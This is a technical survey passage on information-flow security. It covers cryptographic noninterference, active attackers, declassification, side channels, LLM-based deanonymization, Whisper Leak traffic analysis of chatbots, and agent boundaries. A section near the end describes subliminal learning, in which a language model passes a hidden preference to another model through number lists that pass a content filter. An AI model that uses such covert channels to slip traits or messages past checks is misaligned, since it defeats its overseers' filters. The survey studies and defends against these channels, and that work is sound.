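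The reduction shows that the program is secure if the cipher is, but the cipher's security remains an assumption. Nobody has proved that any practical cipher meets this requirement, and a proof would also establish that P differs from NP, which is an open problem. The reduction also covers only an observer of `l`, because someone who can watch the processor's cache during encryption sees more than the box's reply.

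Backes and Pfitzmann apply the same reasoning to whole systems. A designer first proves noninterference for an ideal system without real cryptography, then replaces that system with a real one that no efficient user can tell apart from it. If the low user could guess the bit noticeably better in the real system, checking the guess would distinguish the two systems.

Ordinary noninterference tools can contribute to cryptographic proofs. *A Framework for the Cryptographic Verification* describes how researchers used Joana, a noninterference checker for Java, to establish computational indistinguishability for a program whose clients send encrypted messages over a network that an attacker controls.

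### Encryption in a type checker

Askarov, Hedin and Sabelfeld (2006) warn in *Cryptographically-Masked Flows* that declassifying every ciphertext can permit too much. With a fixed key, some encryption functions map each message to a different ciphertext, so a policy that permits the release of whatever the ciphertext determines also permits the release of the message.

Their alternative keeps noninterference but changes which values look alike to the observer. The model covers probabilistic ciphers, which add a fresh random initial vector to each encryption. Two ciphertexts count as equivalent if they have the same initial vector, whatever their keys and messages. A program is secure if every possible low result for one secret has an equivalent possible result for any other secret. The program `l := enc(k, h)` is secure because every initial vector is possible for every `h`.

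Treating all ciphertexts as equivalent would be simpler, but it would hide leaks like this one:

```
l := enc(k, a);  output l;
if h then l := enc(k, b);
output l
```

The program prints the same ciphertext twice if `h` is false and normally prints two different ones if `h` is true, so the observer can learn `h` without decrypting anything. The program fails under the initial-vector rule because a run with two different vectors has no equivalent when `h` is false.

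A type checker can enforce this definition with few new rules. Encrypting with a secret key gives a low result, while encrypting with a public key leaves the result as secret as the message. Programs may not do arithmetic on keys. Askarov and his co-authors tested a prototype on a backup program that sends encrypted data over a public channel. If the programmer mistakenly sends the variable `data` instead of its encrypted copy, the checker rejects the program.

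### Where masked flows go wrong

The 2006 model assumes that a ciphertext reveals nothing and that decrypting with the wrong key always fails. Real ciphers offer weaker guarantees, so a program the model accepts may still leak. In *On the computational soundness of cryptographically masked flows*, Laud (2007) constructs a program that encrypts a secret, reads the initial vector from the ciphertext, and encrypts the same secret again with that vector plus one. The model accepts the program because the possible vectors don't depend on the secret.

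This program is insecure if it uses counter mode, a standard way to encrypt long messages. Counter mode turns the numbers after the initial vector into blocks of a pad and takes the exclusive-or of each with a block of the message. Adding one to the vector shifts the pad by one block, so the second block of the first ciphertext and the first block of the second ciphertext use the same pad block. Taking the exclusive-or of these two ciphertext blocks cancels the pad and reveals the exclusive-or of the secret's first two blocks.

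Like other possibilistic definitions, the model also ignores how likely each result is. Askarov, Barthe and colleagues (2008), in *Report on safe information release*, give an example in which `h` is a secret bit and `lsb` returns the last bit of a value:

```
if lsb(enc(k, a)) = 1 then l := h
else l := lsb(enc(k, a))
```

Each encryption uses fresh randomness, so its last bit is effectively a coin toss. Both values of `l` are possible for either secret, and the model accepts the program. But `l` equals `h` in half of the runs because the program copies `h` into `l`, and in another quarter by chance. An observer who guesses that `h` equals `l` is right 75% of the time.

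Laud proves that masked flows guarantee computational noninterference under extra conditions. Programs may use only properly generated keys, and may not compute with keys or ciphertexts. The cipher must hide message lengths and which key it used, and detect forged ciphertexts. It must also stay secure if a program encrypts a key under itself, which chosen-plaintext security doesn't guarantee.

These conditions exclude some real programs, such as one that adds an error-correcting code to a ciphertext before sending it. They also exclude deterministic encryption, which gives equal ciphertexts for equal messages. If a program publishes deterministic encryptions of `h` and of 0 under the same key, anyone can see whether `h` is 0. In *Computationally sound typing for Non-Interference*, Courant, Ene and Lakhnech therefore designed a separate type system for deterministic ciphers.

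### A 128-bit key in numbers

Computational noninterference describes what happens as keys grow, so it gives no guarantee for any particular key length. Courant and colleagues prove their result in the concrete security framework, which relates an attacker's advantage to specific amounts of computation.

The simplest attack tries keys one by one. It finds a random 128-bit key within t attempts with probability t/2¹²⁸, much like the guessing limit for termination leaks. An observer with a billion machines that each test a trillion keys per second would test about 3 × 10²⁸ keys in a year and succeed with a probability of about one in 11 billion. Reaching a 50% chance would take 5.4 billion years.

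Key length matters more than equipment. The US encryption standard DES, published in 1977, had 56-bit keys, and one of these machines could test them all in 20 hours.

Security for one key implies security for many, but the usual proof by reduction multiplies the permitted advantage by the number of keys. This factor makes no difference to an asymptotic definition, but it matters in a concrete calculation. For a service with a billion keys, it raises the bound from one in 11 billion to about 9%. The proof then no longer rules out an attack, though this doesn't mean one exists.

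All these figures assume that no attack is faster than trying keys, but a new algorithm can suddenly make that assumption false. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published a mathematical attack on SIKE, the scheme that Hertzbleed had attacked through timing. Their attack broke one version in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor.

### Quantum computers and recorded messages

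Quantum computers change what counts as an efficient test. Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, factors large numbers in polynomial time on a quantum computer. Anyone who can factor the public modulus of an RSA key can calculate the private key. RSA may therefore protect a program against polynomial-time observers with ordinary computers, but cannot protect it against those with large quantum computers. The same is true of elliptic-curve key exchange.

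The threat to 128-bit symmetric keys is much smaller. Grover's algorithm reduces the search from 2¹²⁸ attempts to roughly 2⁶⁴, which must run one after another. At one attempt per microsecond, the search would take about half a million years. Dividing it among a million quantum computers makes it only a thousand times faster, so it would still take about 500 years.

The size of the quantum computer needed to break RSA is uncertain, and published estimates have fallen sharply. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number would take eight hours on 20 million noisy qubits, the error-prone basic units of a quantum computer. In 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to fewer than a million noisy qubits running for less than a week. Both estimates assume an error rate of 0.1% per operation, so the reduction came from better algorithms and error correction rather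 than better hardware.

The total effort hardly changed. Twenty million qubits for eight hours is 160 million qubit-hours, and a million qubits for a week is 168 million. But the size of the machine is the main obstacle, so the attack is closer under the newer estimate.

An observer can record an encrypted conversation today, keep it until a quantum computer is available, and then recover the key from the recorded key exchange and decrypt the rest. A strong 128-bit cipher doesn't prevent this if the two sides agreed on its key using RSA. The observer's computing power therefore matters for as long as the message must stay secret. A medical record sent in 2026 that must stay confidential for 30 years needs a key exchange that will still be secure in 2056.

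Governments have set timetables for replacing the vulnerable methods. NIST, the US standards institute, published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, including ML-KEM for establishing shared keys. Its draft transition plan of November 2024 would deprecate 2,048-bit RSA after 2030 and disallow all RSA and elliptic-curve methods after 2035. In March 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre set targets to plan the move by 2028, move the most important systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. Under the EU's roadmap of June 2025, member states should start by the end of 2026 and protect high-risk systems by the end of 2030.

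Migration protects only messages sent afterwards. An organisation that waits until 2035 cannot take back what observers recorded before then, so data that must stay secret for a long time should move first, even if other systems are easier to change.

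## Attackers who supply inputs

An attacker who can send messages to a system may detect differences that a passive observer would miss. In an example from Di Pierro and colleagues, process A waits for a message `c` and answers it with `d`, while process B does nothing. Suppose a secret determines which of the two is running. If nobody sends `c`, neither process produces anything, and a passive observer learns nothing. An active attacker can send `c` and learn the secret from whether `d` appears. On the ε scale for spies, the gap between A and B is 0 for the passive observer and 1, the maximum, for the active attacker.

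For a batch job, the two-run definition covers this attacker because it compares all low-equivalent starting states, which include every low input that someone could supply at the start. But it doesn't cover inputs that users choose during the run, after seeing some of the output. O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong, in *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, give the example of a program that sends a challenge and waits for the user's response, which the user cannot supply before the program starts.

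### A one-time pad that leaks

Wittbold and Johnson (1990), in *Information Flow in Nondeterministic Systems*, described a system that lets a high user send messages to a low user, although the low user's view is consistent with every possible high input. O’Neill and colleagues write it as a program, simplified here so that all inputs are 0 or 1. H and L are the channels of the high and low users:

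```
while true do
    x := 0 or 1 at random;
    output x to H;
    input y from H;
    output (x xor y) to L
```

The low output is a one-time pad encryption of `y` under the key `x`. If the high user fixes a list of inputs in advance, every sequence of low outputs is possible, whatever the list is. If `x` is a fair coin toss, all sequences of the same length are also equally likely, so comparing probabilities reveals no leak either.

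But the high user sees `x` before choosing `y`. To send a bit z, the user enters `x xor z`, and the program then outputs `x xor x xor z`, which is z. Here the high user sends 1011:

| Bit to send | `x` shown to the high user | `y` entered | Low output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The message always arrives without errors. O'Neill and colleagues point out that the program never receives the message itself, either as an initial value or as an input. A definition that protects only those values therefore misses the leak.

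Clark and Hunt (2008), in *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs*, make the program secure by swapping two lines, so that it reads `y` before it shows `x`. The high user must then choose `y` without knowing the key, so the low output stays random. Clark and Hunt trace the example to a 1958 paper by Claude Shannon, who showed that a sender with extra information about a channel can sometimes transmit more through it.

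The high user in this example may be a Trojan horse, a malicious program planted among the secret data. It can read secrets but needs a way to get them out. An honest user can also leak a secret this way by accident. Clark and Hunt describe an example by David Sands in which a website asks Alice for her card number and then gives her a "special offer" code to enter later. The code is her encrypted card number. When she enters it, the site decrypts it and sends the number to Bob.

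Suppose the card number is a single bit c and the site picks a random bit k. The code is `k xor c`, and the site later sends Bob the xor of k and whatever Alice enters. Each value Bob could receive is consistent with every pair of inputs from Alice, so the site passes a test with fixed inputs. But if Alice copies the code as instructed, Bob receives c.

### Comparing strategies

Wittbold and Johnson's remedy is to protect the way a high user chooses inputs, as well as the inputs themselves. A strategy is a function from everything a user has seen so far to that user's next input. Their condition, nondeducibility on strategies, requires that

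> if the low user's strategy stays the same, changing the high user's strategy does not change the set of possible low views.

The one-time pad program violates this condition because one strategy produces only zeros on the low channel and another produces only ones. The version that reads `y` first satisfies the condition, because no strategy can use the current value of `x`.

O'Neill and colleagues adapted the condition to a programming language. For programs that make random choices with known probabilities, they require each low view to have the same probability under every high strategy. With a fair coin, this requirement also correctly separates the two versions of the program.

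If the probabilities are unknown, O'Neill and colleagues instead fix all the choices before the run and require security for every possible list of them. This protects against a low user who can predict the choices, but Clark and Hunt object that it no longer distinguishes the two versions, because once `x` is fixed, the low output reveals `y` in both. The stricter condition suits choices made by an unknown scheduler, but it is too strict for a program that deliberately uses randomness to hide something.

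O'Neill and colleagues also prove that a type system in the style of Volpano, Smith and Irvine enforces all their conditions, although its rules do not mention strategies. It forbids loops with high conditions and lets programs send only low expressions to the low channel. It also rejects some secure programs. Because `y` comes from the high channel, it classifies `x xor y` as high and rejects the secure version along with the insecure one.

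For a system with finitely many states, a tool can check the conditions directly. Cassez, van der Meyden and Zhang (2010), in *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security*, studied systems whose users share a clock. They compared the fixed-input test, the strategy condition, and a stronger condition called restrictiveness, which compares states one step at a time:

| Condition | Cost of checking |
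|---|---|
| Fixed inputs | PSPACE-complete: memory grows at most polynomially with the size of the system |
| Strategies | EXPSPACE-complete: memory grows exponentially in the worst case |
| Restrictiveness | Polynomial time |

Restrictiveness implies security against strategies, so a designer can use it as an easy sufficient test, but it rejects some secure systems. In one of the researchers' examples, the machine randomly picks one of two patterns to show the low user. The high user's first action determines only whether the machine picks immediately or one step later. The low user sees the same possibilities in both cases, but a step-by-step comparison fails because the choice happens at different times.

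Cassez and colleagues note that the fixed-input and strategy conditions coincide in asynchronous models, where users may not know how many actions others have taken. But the conditions can still differ without a shared clock if the program stops and waits for each input, as the one-time pad program shows.

### When fixed inputs are enough

The one-time pad attack needs a random `x`. Clark and Hunt prove that a deterministic program is secure against all strategies exactly when it is secure against fixed input streams, which are lists of inputs that users choose before the run. A high user who knows everything the other users will enter can predict every output of such a program, so reacting to outputs gives that user no advantage over a fixed stream.

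The proof turns any successful pair of strategies into a pair of streams:

1. Suppose two high strategies produce different low views while the low strategy stays the same. Clark and Hunt first show that it is enough to consider strategies that make no random choices.
2. The program and the strategies are then deterministic, so each high strategy produces only one run. Record the inputs in both runs.
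3. Replay each run with its recorded high inputs as a fixed stream. Use the low inputs from the first run in both replays.
4. The first replay is identical to the first run. The second follows the original second run until the low user sees something different from the first, because until then the low strategy would have supplied the same inputs anyway. The low views therefore still differ.

Fixed streams can expose quite indirect leaks, such as this one, adapted from Clark and Hunt:

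```
input h from H;
if h = 0 then input a from L;
input b from L;
output b to L
```

The program outputs only a value that the low user entered, but the secret `h` determines which one. If the low input stream starts with 0 and then 1, the program outputs 1 when `h` is 0, and 0 otherwise.

A tester can therefore use lists of inputs for an ordinary single-threaded program, but needs strategies for a program that generates random keys or whose behaviour depends on a scheduler.

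Both approaches assume that users eventually supply every input the program requests. Rafnsson, Hedin and Sabelfeld warn in *Securing Interactive Programs* (2012) that a program can be secure under this assumption and still leak whether an input arrived. For example, `input y from H; output 1 to L` always outputs 1, but only after the high user has entered something. In a concurrent program, such leaks can together reveal the whole secret, just as hangs can when each thread tests one bit.

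### Letting an attacker choose what to release

Active attackers can also exploit deliberate releases. Suppose `x` and `y` are secret bits and `u` is untrusted, which means that the attacker can set it:

```
if u = 0 then output declassify(x)
else output declassify(y)
```

Gradual release accepts this program because the program marks both releases. But the attacker decides which secret the program reveals, and the programmer may have intended to release `y` only in rare circumstances.

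Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers introduced robust declassification in 2001 to prevent this, on the principle that an active attacker should learn no more than a passive one. *Adjoining Declassification and Attack Models by Abstract Interpretation* (Giacobazzi and Mastroeni, 2005) explains how the 2001 method finds what an observer can learn. The method starts with the states that look alike to the observer and separates any that lead to visibly different runs. The system has to declassify whatever information this reveals.

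In 2004 Myers, Andrei Sabelfeld and Zdancewic defined robustness for programs in which an attacker supplies some of the code. For an attacker who supplies only data, the condition is

> if two secrets lead to the same observations under one untrusted input, they do so under every other untrusted input.

The secrets are pairs (x, y). When `u = 0`, the program prints 0 for both (0, 0) and (0, 1). When `u = 1`, it prints 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second, so it violates the condition. The program `output declassify(x) + u` satisfies the condition, because the attacker can change the number printed but always learns exactly `x`.

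A type checker can enforce robustness by tracking which data is trusted as well as which is secret. It allows a release only if untrusted data has affected neither the decision to release nor the value released. The checker rejects the program that chooses between `x` and `y` because its decision depends on `u`.

This rule also rejects a PIN check. A guess of 1111 produces "wrong" whether the PIN is 1234 or 5678, but a guess of 1234 produces different results for the two PINs. To allow the check, the programmer has to endorse the guess, which means declaring that the program may treat it as trusted.

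Endorsement can also create a vulnerability. Suppose Alice and Bob submit sealed bids to an auction program. Bob cannot read Alice's bid, but he can supply code that runs `bob := alice + 1`. This passes a confidentiality check because it only moves secret data into another secret variable. If the program then endorses `bob` as a genuine bid, Bob outbids Alice by the smallest possible amount without seeing her bid.

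In 2017 Ethan Cecchetti, Myers and Owen Arden proposed transparent endorsement, which forbids a program from endorsing data that the supplier could not have read. They combined it with robust declassification in a condition called nonmalleable information flow. The name comes from cryptography, where a cipher is malleable if someone can turn an encrypted bid into an encryption of a related bid without decrypting it.

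Programs that hang complicate these conditions. Soloviev, Balliu and Guanciale (2023), in *Security Properties through the Lens of Modal Logic*, report a potential problem with how termination-insensitive robust declassification treats termination. The following program illustrates the difficulty:

`(if u = 1 then (while true do skip)); output declassify(x)`

When `u = 1`, the program hangs for both values of `x`. If two hung runs count as giving the same observations, the condition rejects the program, because any other `u` reveals `x`. An attacker who supplies code can always write an infinite loop, so the condition would reject every program that releases a secret after running that code.

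One repair is to treat two secrets as looking alike under an input only if both runs finish. The condition then accepts the program, but it still rejects `if u = 0 then output declassify(x)`, which finishes without printing anything when `u = 1`. The attacker decides whether the release happens in both programs, yet the repaired condition rejects only the one that finishes when there is no release. Cecchetti's *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* deals with hangs explicitly, allowing a program to leak through them only where an attacker cannot control the leak.

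### Choosing each query from earlier answers

Robustness limits what an attacker can cause a program to release, but many systems have to answer queries that the attacker chooses. For these systems, we also need to know how quickly the answers reveal the secret. *An information-theoretic model for adaptive side-channel attacks* (Köpf and Basin, 2007) describes an attack as a tree. Each node holds a knowledge set, the attacker's query divides that set into blocks, and the system's answer shows which block contains the secret.

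In an example like theirs, a key is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and query m reveals whether the key is at most m. The attacker starts with query 2, which leaves either {1, 2} or {3, 4}. Query 1 then identifies the key in the first case and query 3 in the second, so two queries are always enough. An attacker who has to choose both queries in advance cannot always identify the key. For instance, queries 1 and 2 don't separate 3 from 4.

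If all four keys are equally likely, the attacker starts with 2 bits of Shannon entropy. The table gives the average amount left, assuming that random queries are 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability:

| Attacker | After one query | After two queries |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the answers to random queries, but not the queries | 1.46 bits | 1.15 bits |
| Sees random queries and their answers | 1.13 bits | 0.71 bits |
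| Chooses both queries in advance | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| Chooses the second query after the first answer | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Hiding the queries slows the attacker down but doesn't protect the key. The answer to a random query is "yes" every time for key 1, two-thirds of the time for key 2, one-third for key 3 and never for key 4. With enough answers, the attacker can identify the key from how often the answer is "yes".

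Adaptive queries help much more when there are many keys. For a 32-bit key, an attacker who halves the knowledge set with each query needs 32 queries. An attacker who fixes the list in advance needs all 4,294,967,295 possible queries, because only query m separates key m from key m + 1. But adapting doesn't help in the attack that tests one bit of the secret per run, because the same list of inputs works for every secret.

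If a program is deterministic, treats each query separately and keeps the same secret, an attacker who bases each query on earlier answers may need fewer queries, but learns no more than one who sends every possible query. Noninterference therefore needs no special treatment of adaptive queries in this case, because a single query that distinguishes two secrets already violates it. A designer who wants to limit the number of attempts does need to consider adaptive queries.

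Köpf and Basin measure resistance by the uncertainty that remains after n steps of the best possible attack. This uncertainty never increases as n grows. Trying every attack to find the best one quickly becomes impossible. With yes-or-no answers, a ten-step strategy must specify a query for 1,023 different situations, so 100 possible queries give 100¹⁰²³ strategies.

### Scripts that imitate the user

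Web pages often run scripts from several companies alongside the user's private data. Suppose a page is allowed to give an advertiser's script the user's location only after the user clicks "Share". A passive script has to wait for the user to click, but an active one can trigger the release by generating a click itself.

*Knowledge-based Security of Dynamic Secrets for Reactive Programs* (2018) considers scripts that can simulate user actions, add elements to the page and register event handlers, code that runs when something happens on the page. Its defence extends a version of secure multi-execution that supports declassification. It treats anything a script generates differently from what the user does, so that scripts cannot manipulate the release policy. In the example, a simulated click would not release the location.

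The paper proves that its system satisfies robust declassification, so an active script can obtain no more information than a passive one. However, its definition of security is progress-insensitive, so the proof does not rule out leaks through whether the page keeps responding.

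## Observers who predict better than the definition assumed

Neither skill at prediction nor unlimited computing power helps an attacker against a program whose observations are identical, or have the same probabilities, for every secret. Any result the attacker computes from those observations, whether by counting or by training a neural network, is as likely for one secret as for any other. If the attacker's best guess was right with probability p before the run, it is still right with probability p afterwards.

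The definition of a knowledge set already assumes an observer who makes every valid deduction, so no person or machine can correctly rule out more secrets from the same observation.

Better prediction can still help an attacker in these ways:

- The attacker may use a signal that the definition leaves out, such as the size of an encrypted message.
- If the definition assumes limited computing power, the attacker may find a faster method.
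- The attacker may start with a better prior. A limit on leakage restricts how much a run improves the attacker's chances, whatever they were at the start.
- The attacker may recognise that several runs or records concern the same person and combine them.
- The attacker may need fewer samples to exploit a small ε.

The last advantage can be large. In the earlier timing example, averaging over 100 inputs exposed a difference that was smaller than the noise on any one of them. But no way of combining measurements can exceed the limit set by the total variation distance between complete runs.

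### Inference without leakage

An observer may also know a secret that the system never revealed. Suppose a forum stores each member's home city as high data and their posts as low data. The program copies the posts to a public web page and never reads the city, so it satisfies noninterference.

Suppose that 1% of members live in Geneva, that 60% of those members mention a certain tram line, and that 0.1% of the others do. A reader who knows these figures and sees a post about the tram can infer a probability of about 86% that its author lives in Geneva. For a reader who has never heard of the tram, the probability remains 1%.

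Deleting the city from the forum's database would not change either reader's estimate. If an observer can estimate a secret equally well when the system doesn't have it, the system isn't leaking it. The forum could relabel the posts as high, but then it couldn't publish them.

Language models are good at this kind of inference. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Staab and colleagues, whose models inferred location, occupation and income from ordinary text, and a system by Du and colleagues that extracted personal attributes with a reported accuracy of 85–92%.

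Lermen and colleagues went further and tried to identify the authors. So that they could check the answers, they chose users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They then had a language model remove names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search correctly identified 226 of the 338 users, or 67%, and about 90% of the identifications it made were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

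In a larger test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. Precision is the share of claimed matches that are correct, and recall is the share of people the attacker finds. At 99% precision, the results were:

| Method | Recall |
|---|---|
| Compare lists of attributes such as employer and city | 0.1% |
| Search for profiles with similar meaning | 4.4% |
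| Search, then have a language model reason about the best candidates | 45.1% |

The accounts were the same in every row, so the improvement came entirely from how the observer processed them.

Combining more records also helps. In a test on Reddit, the researchers split each user's posts about films into two profiles and tried to match them. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for users whose two profiles had one film in common and 48.1% for those with ten or more.

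These recall figures probably overstate the danger to people trying to hide, because they come from users who linked to their LinkedIn profiles and so weren't hiding. A smaller test used real interview transcripts that Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. Of 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the agent identified nine correctly and two wrongly, although the researchers had to judge the matches by hand.

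Removing names from text therefore gives only partial protection. *Whistledown* (2025) describes a privacy tool for chatbot users and lists inference from the meaning of a text among the tool's most fundamental limitations.

Lermen and colleagues also write, mistakenly, that differential privacy assumes attackers who use direct matching or statistical queries. Its bound holds however an attacker processes the output. The bound doesn't protect the forum because publishing posts word for word does not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε.

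### Information relative to a predictor

Shannon's measure of information doesn't depend on who is reading, so it cannot express the difference between the two readers of the tram post. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that can. Let V be the set of predictors an observer is able to use. Each predictor f takes an observation x, or nothing, and returns a probability for every possible secret y. Then:

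- H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that predictors in V can reach or approach when they see the observation.
- H_V(Y) is the same quantity when they see nothing.
- The predictive V-information is I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

The logarithm penalises a predictor for giving the true secret a low probability. The observer may always ignore the observation, so V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information.

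The earlier program reveals a random bit and its exclusive-or with a secret bit. If the observer can only add up weighted bits and convert the total into a probability, its best prediction is always 50%, so the V-information is zero. If someone first computes the exclusive-or of the two visible bits for the observer, the result is the secret, and the V-information rises to one bit. Shannon's measure is one bit in both cases.

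Processing data can never increase the Shannon information it carries about a secret, a rule called the data processing inequality, but it can increase the V-information. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting an RSA message, which greatly increases what a person can predict from it. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that the two results are consistent because processing only makes existing information easier to use.

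Xu and colleagues prove that if the observation and the secret are independent, V-information is zero for every set of predictors, which agrees with the result for noninterference. But zero V-information for one set of predictors does not mean that an observer can't guess the secret. In the exclusive-or example, V-information is zero for the observer with weighted bits, who can still guess the secret 75% of the time. This is possible because V-information scores the stated probabilities rather than the best guess.

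A more capable observer may have less V-information. Suppose a secret bit is 1 nine times out of ten and a program prints it. An observer who can only assume even odds beforehand starts with one bit of uncertainty and gains one bit. An observer who knows the 90% figure starts with 0.47 bits of uncertainty and gains 0.47, which is less because this observer was better informed before the run. A security review should therefore report how well the observer predicts before and after the run, as well as the difference.

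Xu and colleagues also show how to estimate V-information from samples with a known margin of error, if the set of predictors is not too complex. The estimate applies only to that set, so a low value for today's models does not put an upper limit on the value for next year's.

An observer may also be able to run an attack but never think of it. In *Gaming Security by Obscurity*, Pavlovic (2011) points out that modern cryptography limits the attacker's computing power but still treats the attacker as an "omnipotent programmer" who finds every workable algorithm. He proposes models in which attackers have a limited ability to devise attacks, and defenders study the attackers' methods and adapt.

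Such models may describe real attackers better, but any security that depends on attackers failing to think of an attack is vulnerable to AI. Lermen and colleagues note that their AI models use the same clues a skilled investigator would recognise, at a much lower cost. The effort of investigating pseudonymous accounts had been their main protection. By contrast, a definition that already covers every efficient test does not weaken when attackers invent better tests, although someone may still disprove the assumptions behind a particular cipher.

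### Topics in encrypted chatbot traffic

Many definitions for interactive programs assume that an observer cannot see messages on a secret channel at all. Blaabjerg and Askarov, in *Towards Language-Based Mitigation of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, show what this misses:

```
count := 0;
while count < h do
    send 1 to Alice;
    count := count + 1
```

The secret `h` affects only messages to Alice, who is allowed to know it, so the usual definitions accept the program. But someone watching the network can count the encrypted messages and learn `h` exactly. Other programs leak through the recipient, size or timing of a message.

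Many chatbot services similarly send each token of an answer, which is a word or part of a word, as soon as the language model produces it. The usual encryption for web traffic adds a roughly constant number of bytes to each message, so the size of an encrypted message reveals the length of its contents.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could recognise the topic of a conversation from the sizes and timings of its traffic alone. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and put each to 28 models up to 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions, trained three kinds of classifier on the recorded traffic, and tested them on versions of the question the classifiers had not seen.

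McDonald and Bar Or scored each classifier by the area under its precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier for each model scored between 71% and 100%, and for 17 models it scored above 97%. They write that 17 models exceeded 98%, but their table shows only 12. Message sizes alone were enough for most models.

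A real eavesdropper would see far more unrelated conversations. With 10,000 of them for every target conversation, the researchers project that an attacker could find 20% of the targets with 100% precision on 17 models. The evidence for this projection is weak. For several of those models, the projected precision drops to 10.5% when the attacker tries to find half of the targets, which is what a single false alarm among about 2,340 test conversations would produce. Even if a test of that size produces no false alarms, the true rate could still be one in 780, which would reduce precision at 20% recall to under 2%. The experiment shows convincingly that traffic reveals this topic, but not that an eavesdropper could reliably pick out rare conversations.

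The researchers tested three defences:

| Defence | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Add random text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Send tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Insert fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% |

OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025, before the paper appeared. McDonald and Bar Or think random padding probably removes the practical risk from current attacks, but warn that better methods could change this.

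Random padding is weak because an observer can average it out. Suppose the tokens in one answer average one byte longer than those in another, and the service adds between 0 and 31 random bytes to each token. The padding has a standard deviation of about 9.2 bytes. Over 400 tokens, the standard error of its average is about 0.46 bytes, so the one-byte difference is more than two standard errors.

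Blaabjerg and Askarov instead make the visible traffic independent of the secret. Their language, SELENE, separates the decision to send something from the choice of what to send. In this example, a doctor's program refers a patient to a clinic if a test is positive:

```
schedule(Clinic, size, 300);
input id from Patient;
input positive from Patient;
if positive then queue(Clinic, id)
```

The first line commits the program to sending a message of a fixed size after 300 units of time. If the test is negative, the system sends dummy data. The encrypted traffic looks the same either way, so no classifier can use it to determine the result, however much data it has. The researchers prove that every program their type checker accepts satisfies a timing-sensitive and progress-sensitive definition of noninterference.

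This approach is less flexible. A program may schedule messages only when the decision to schedule them doesn't depend on secrets. If the patient replies after the 300 units have passed, the referral misses its slot. A chatbot that worked this way would have to fix the size and timing of its messages in advance, and pad short answers to match long ones.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

A check on what data appears to contain can miss information that another observer picks up. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which one language model passes on a preference to a related model through data that never mentions it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with several animals. For wolves, it worked like this:

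1. They told a "teacher" model to love wolves and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They trained a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. They asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

Before training, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers when the test began with the same standing instructions as the training, which identified the model as Qwen. The figure was 19.9% when the instructions identified it as ChatGPT, and 12.9% without instructions.

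The effect also depended on the training method. The researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. The preference transferred weakly or not at all if the addition was too small or too large, and it disappeared when they retrained the whole model. They conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a reliable channel.

This result is consistent with the guarantee for identical distributions, because the teacher's preference changed the probabilities of the numbers, so the teacher never satisfied probabilistic noninterference. The filter checked only the format. Nief and colleagues also report a finding by Schrodi and colleagues that the effect disappears if training skips the tokens on which the teacher and student would make different predictions.

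The fragility shows that some students fail to pick up the preference, but the numbers could still contain it, and another training method or a statistical test might detect it. Ruling out such a channel requires examining how the data was produced, because testing a few students covers only those students.

### Boundaries around agents

Some AI safety researchers want AI systems to respect the boundaries of people and other living things, and have tried to define those boundaries by information flow. Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, divides the world into four parts: the inside of the living system (V), its actions (A), its perceptions (P) and the environment (E). The definition uses conditional mutual information, written I(X; Y | Z), which measures how much X reveals about Y to someone who already knows Z. With a prime marking the next moment in time, the two flows across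 the boundary are:

- infiltration: I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P)
- exfiltration: I(P′, E′; V | A, P, E)

Critch combines each quantity over time, for instance by taking the average or the maximum. If both results are zero, the environment affects the inside only through perceptions, and the inside affects the environment only through actions. Actions and perceptions then form a Markov blanket, a set of variables that makes the inside and the environment independent for anyone who knows its values.

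An observer can learn what is inside even when exfiltration is zero. If a person thinks of a bit and says it aloud, everyone nearby knows the bit. Exfiltration is still zero, because anyone who knows what the person said learns nothing more from the thought. The definition treats every action as a permitted release, so a machine that works out people's thoughts from their words and faces would cross no boundary. People might still object, and *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* observes that someone who expects an unwanted observer to predict them well will probably take evasive action.

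The definition also assumes an unusually well-informed observer. Critch uses complete descriptions of the world, with nothing simplified or left out, and mutual information places no limit on computing power. Anyone who measures a real boundary has to use fewer variables, which can cause errors in both directions:

- If a microphone records the spoken bit wrongly 10% of the time, and the next state of the room depends on what the person really said, the measured exfiltration is 0.47 bits although the true value is zero.
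- If a secret escapes as in the exclusive-or example, someone who records only one of the two visible bits measures no exfiltration at all.

The result also depends on which histories are likely. A lock that nobody ever tries to pick has zero infiltration, even if it is easy to pick. The measurement is irrelevant if an attacker behaves differently from the assumed environment.

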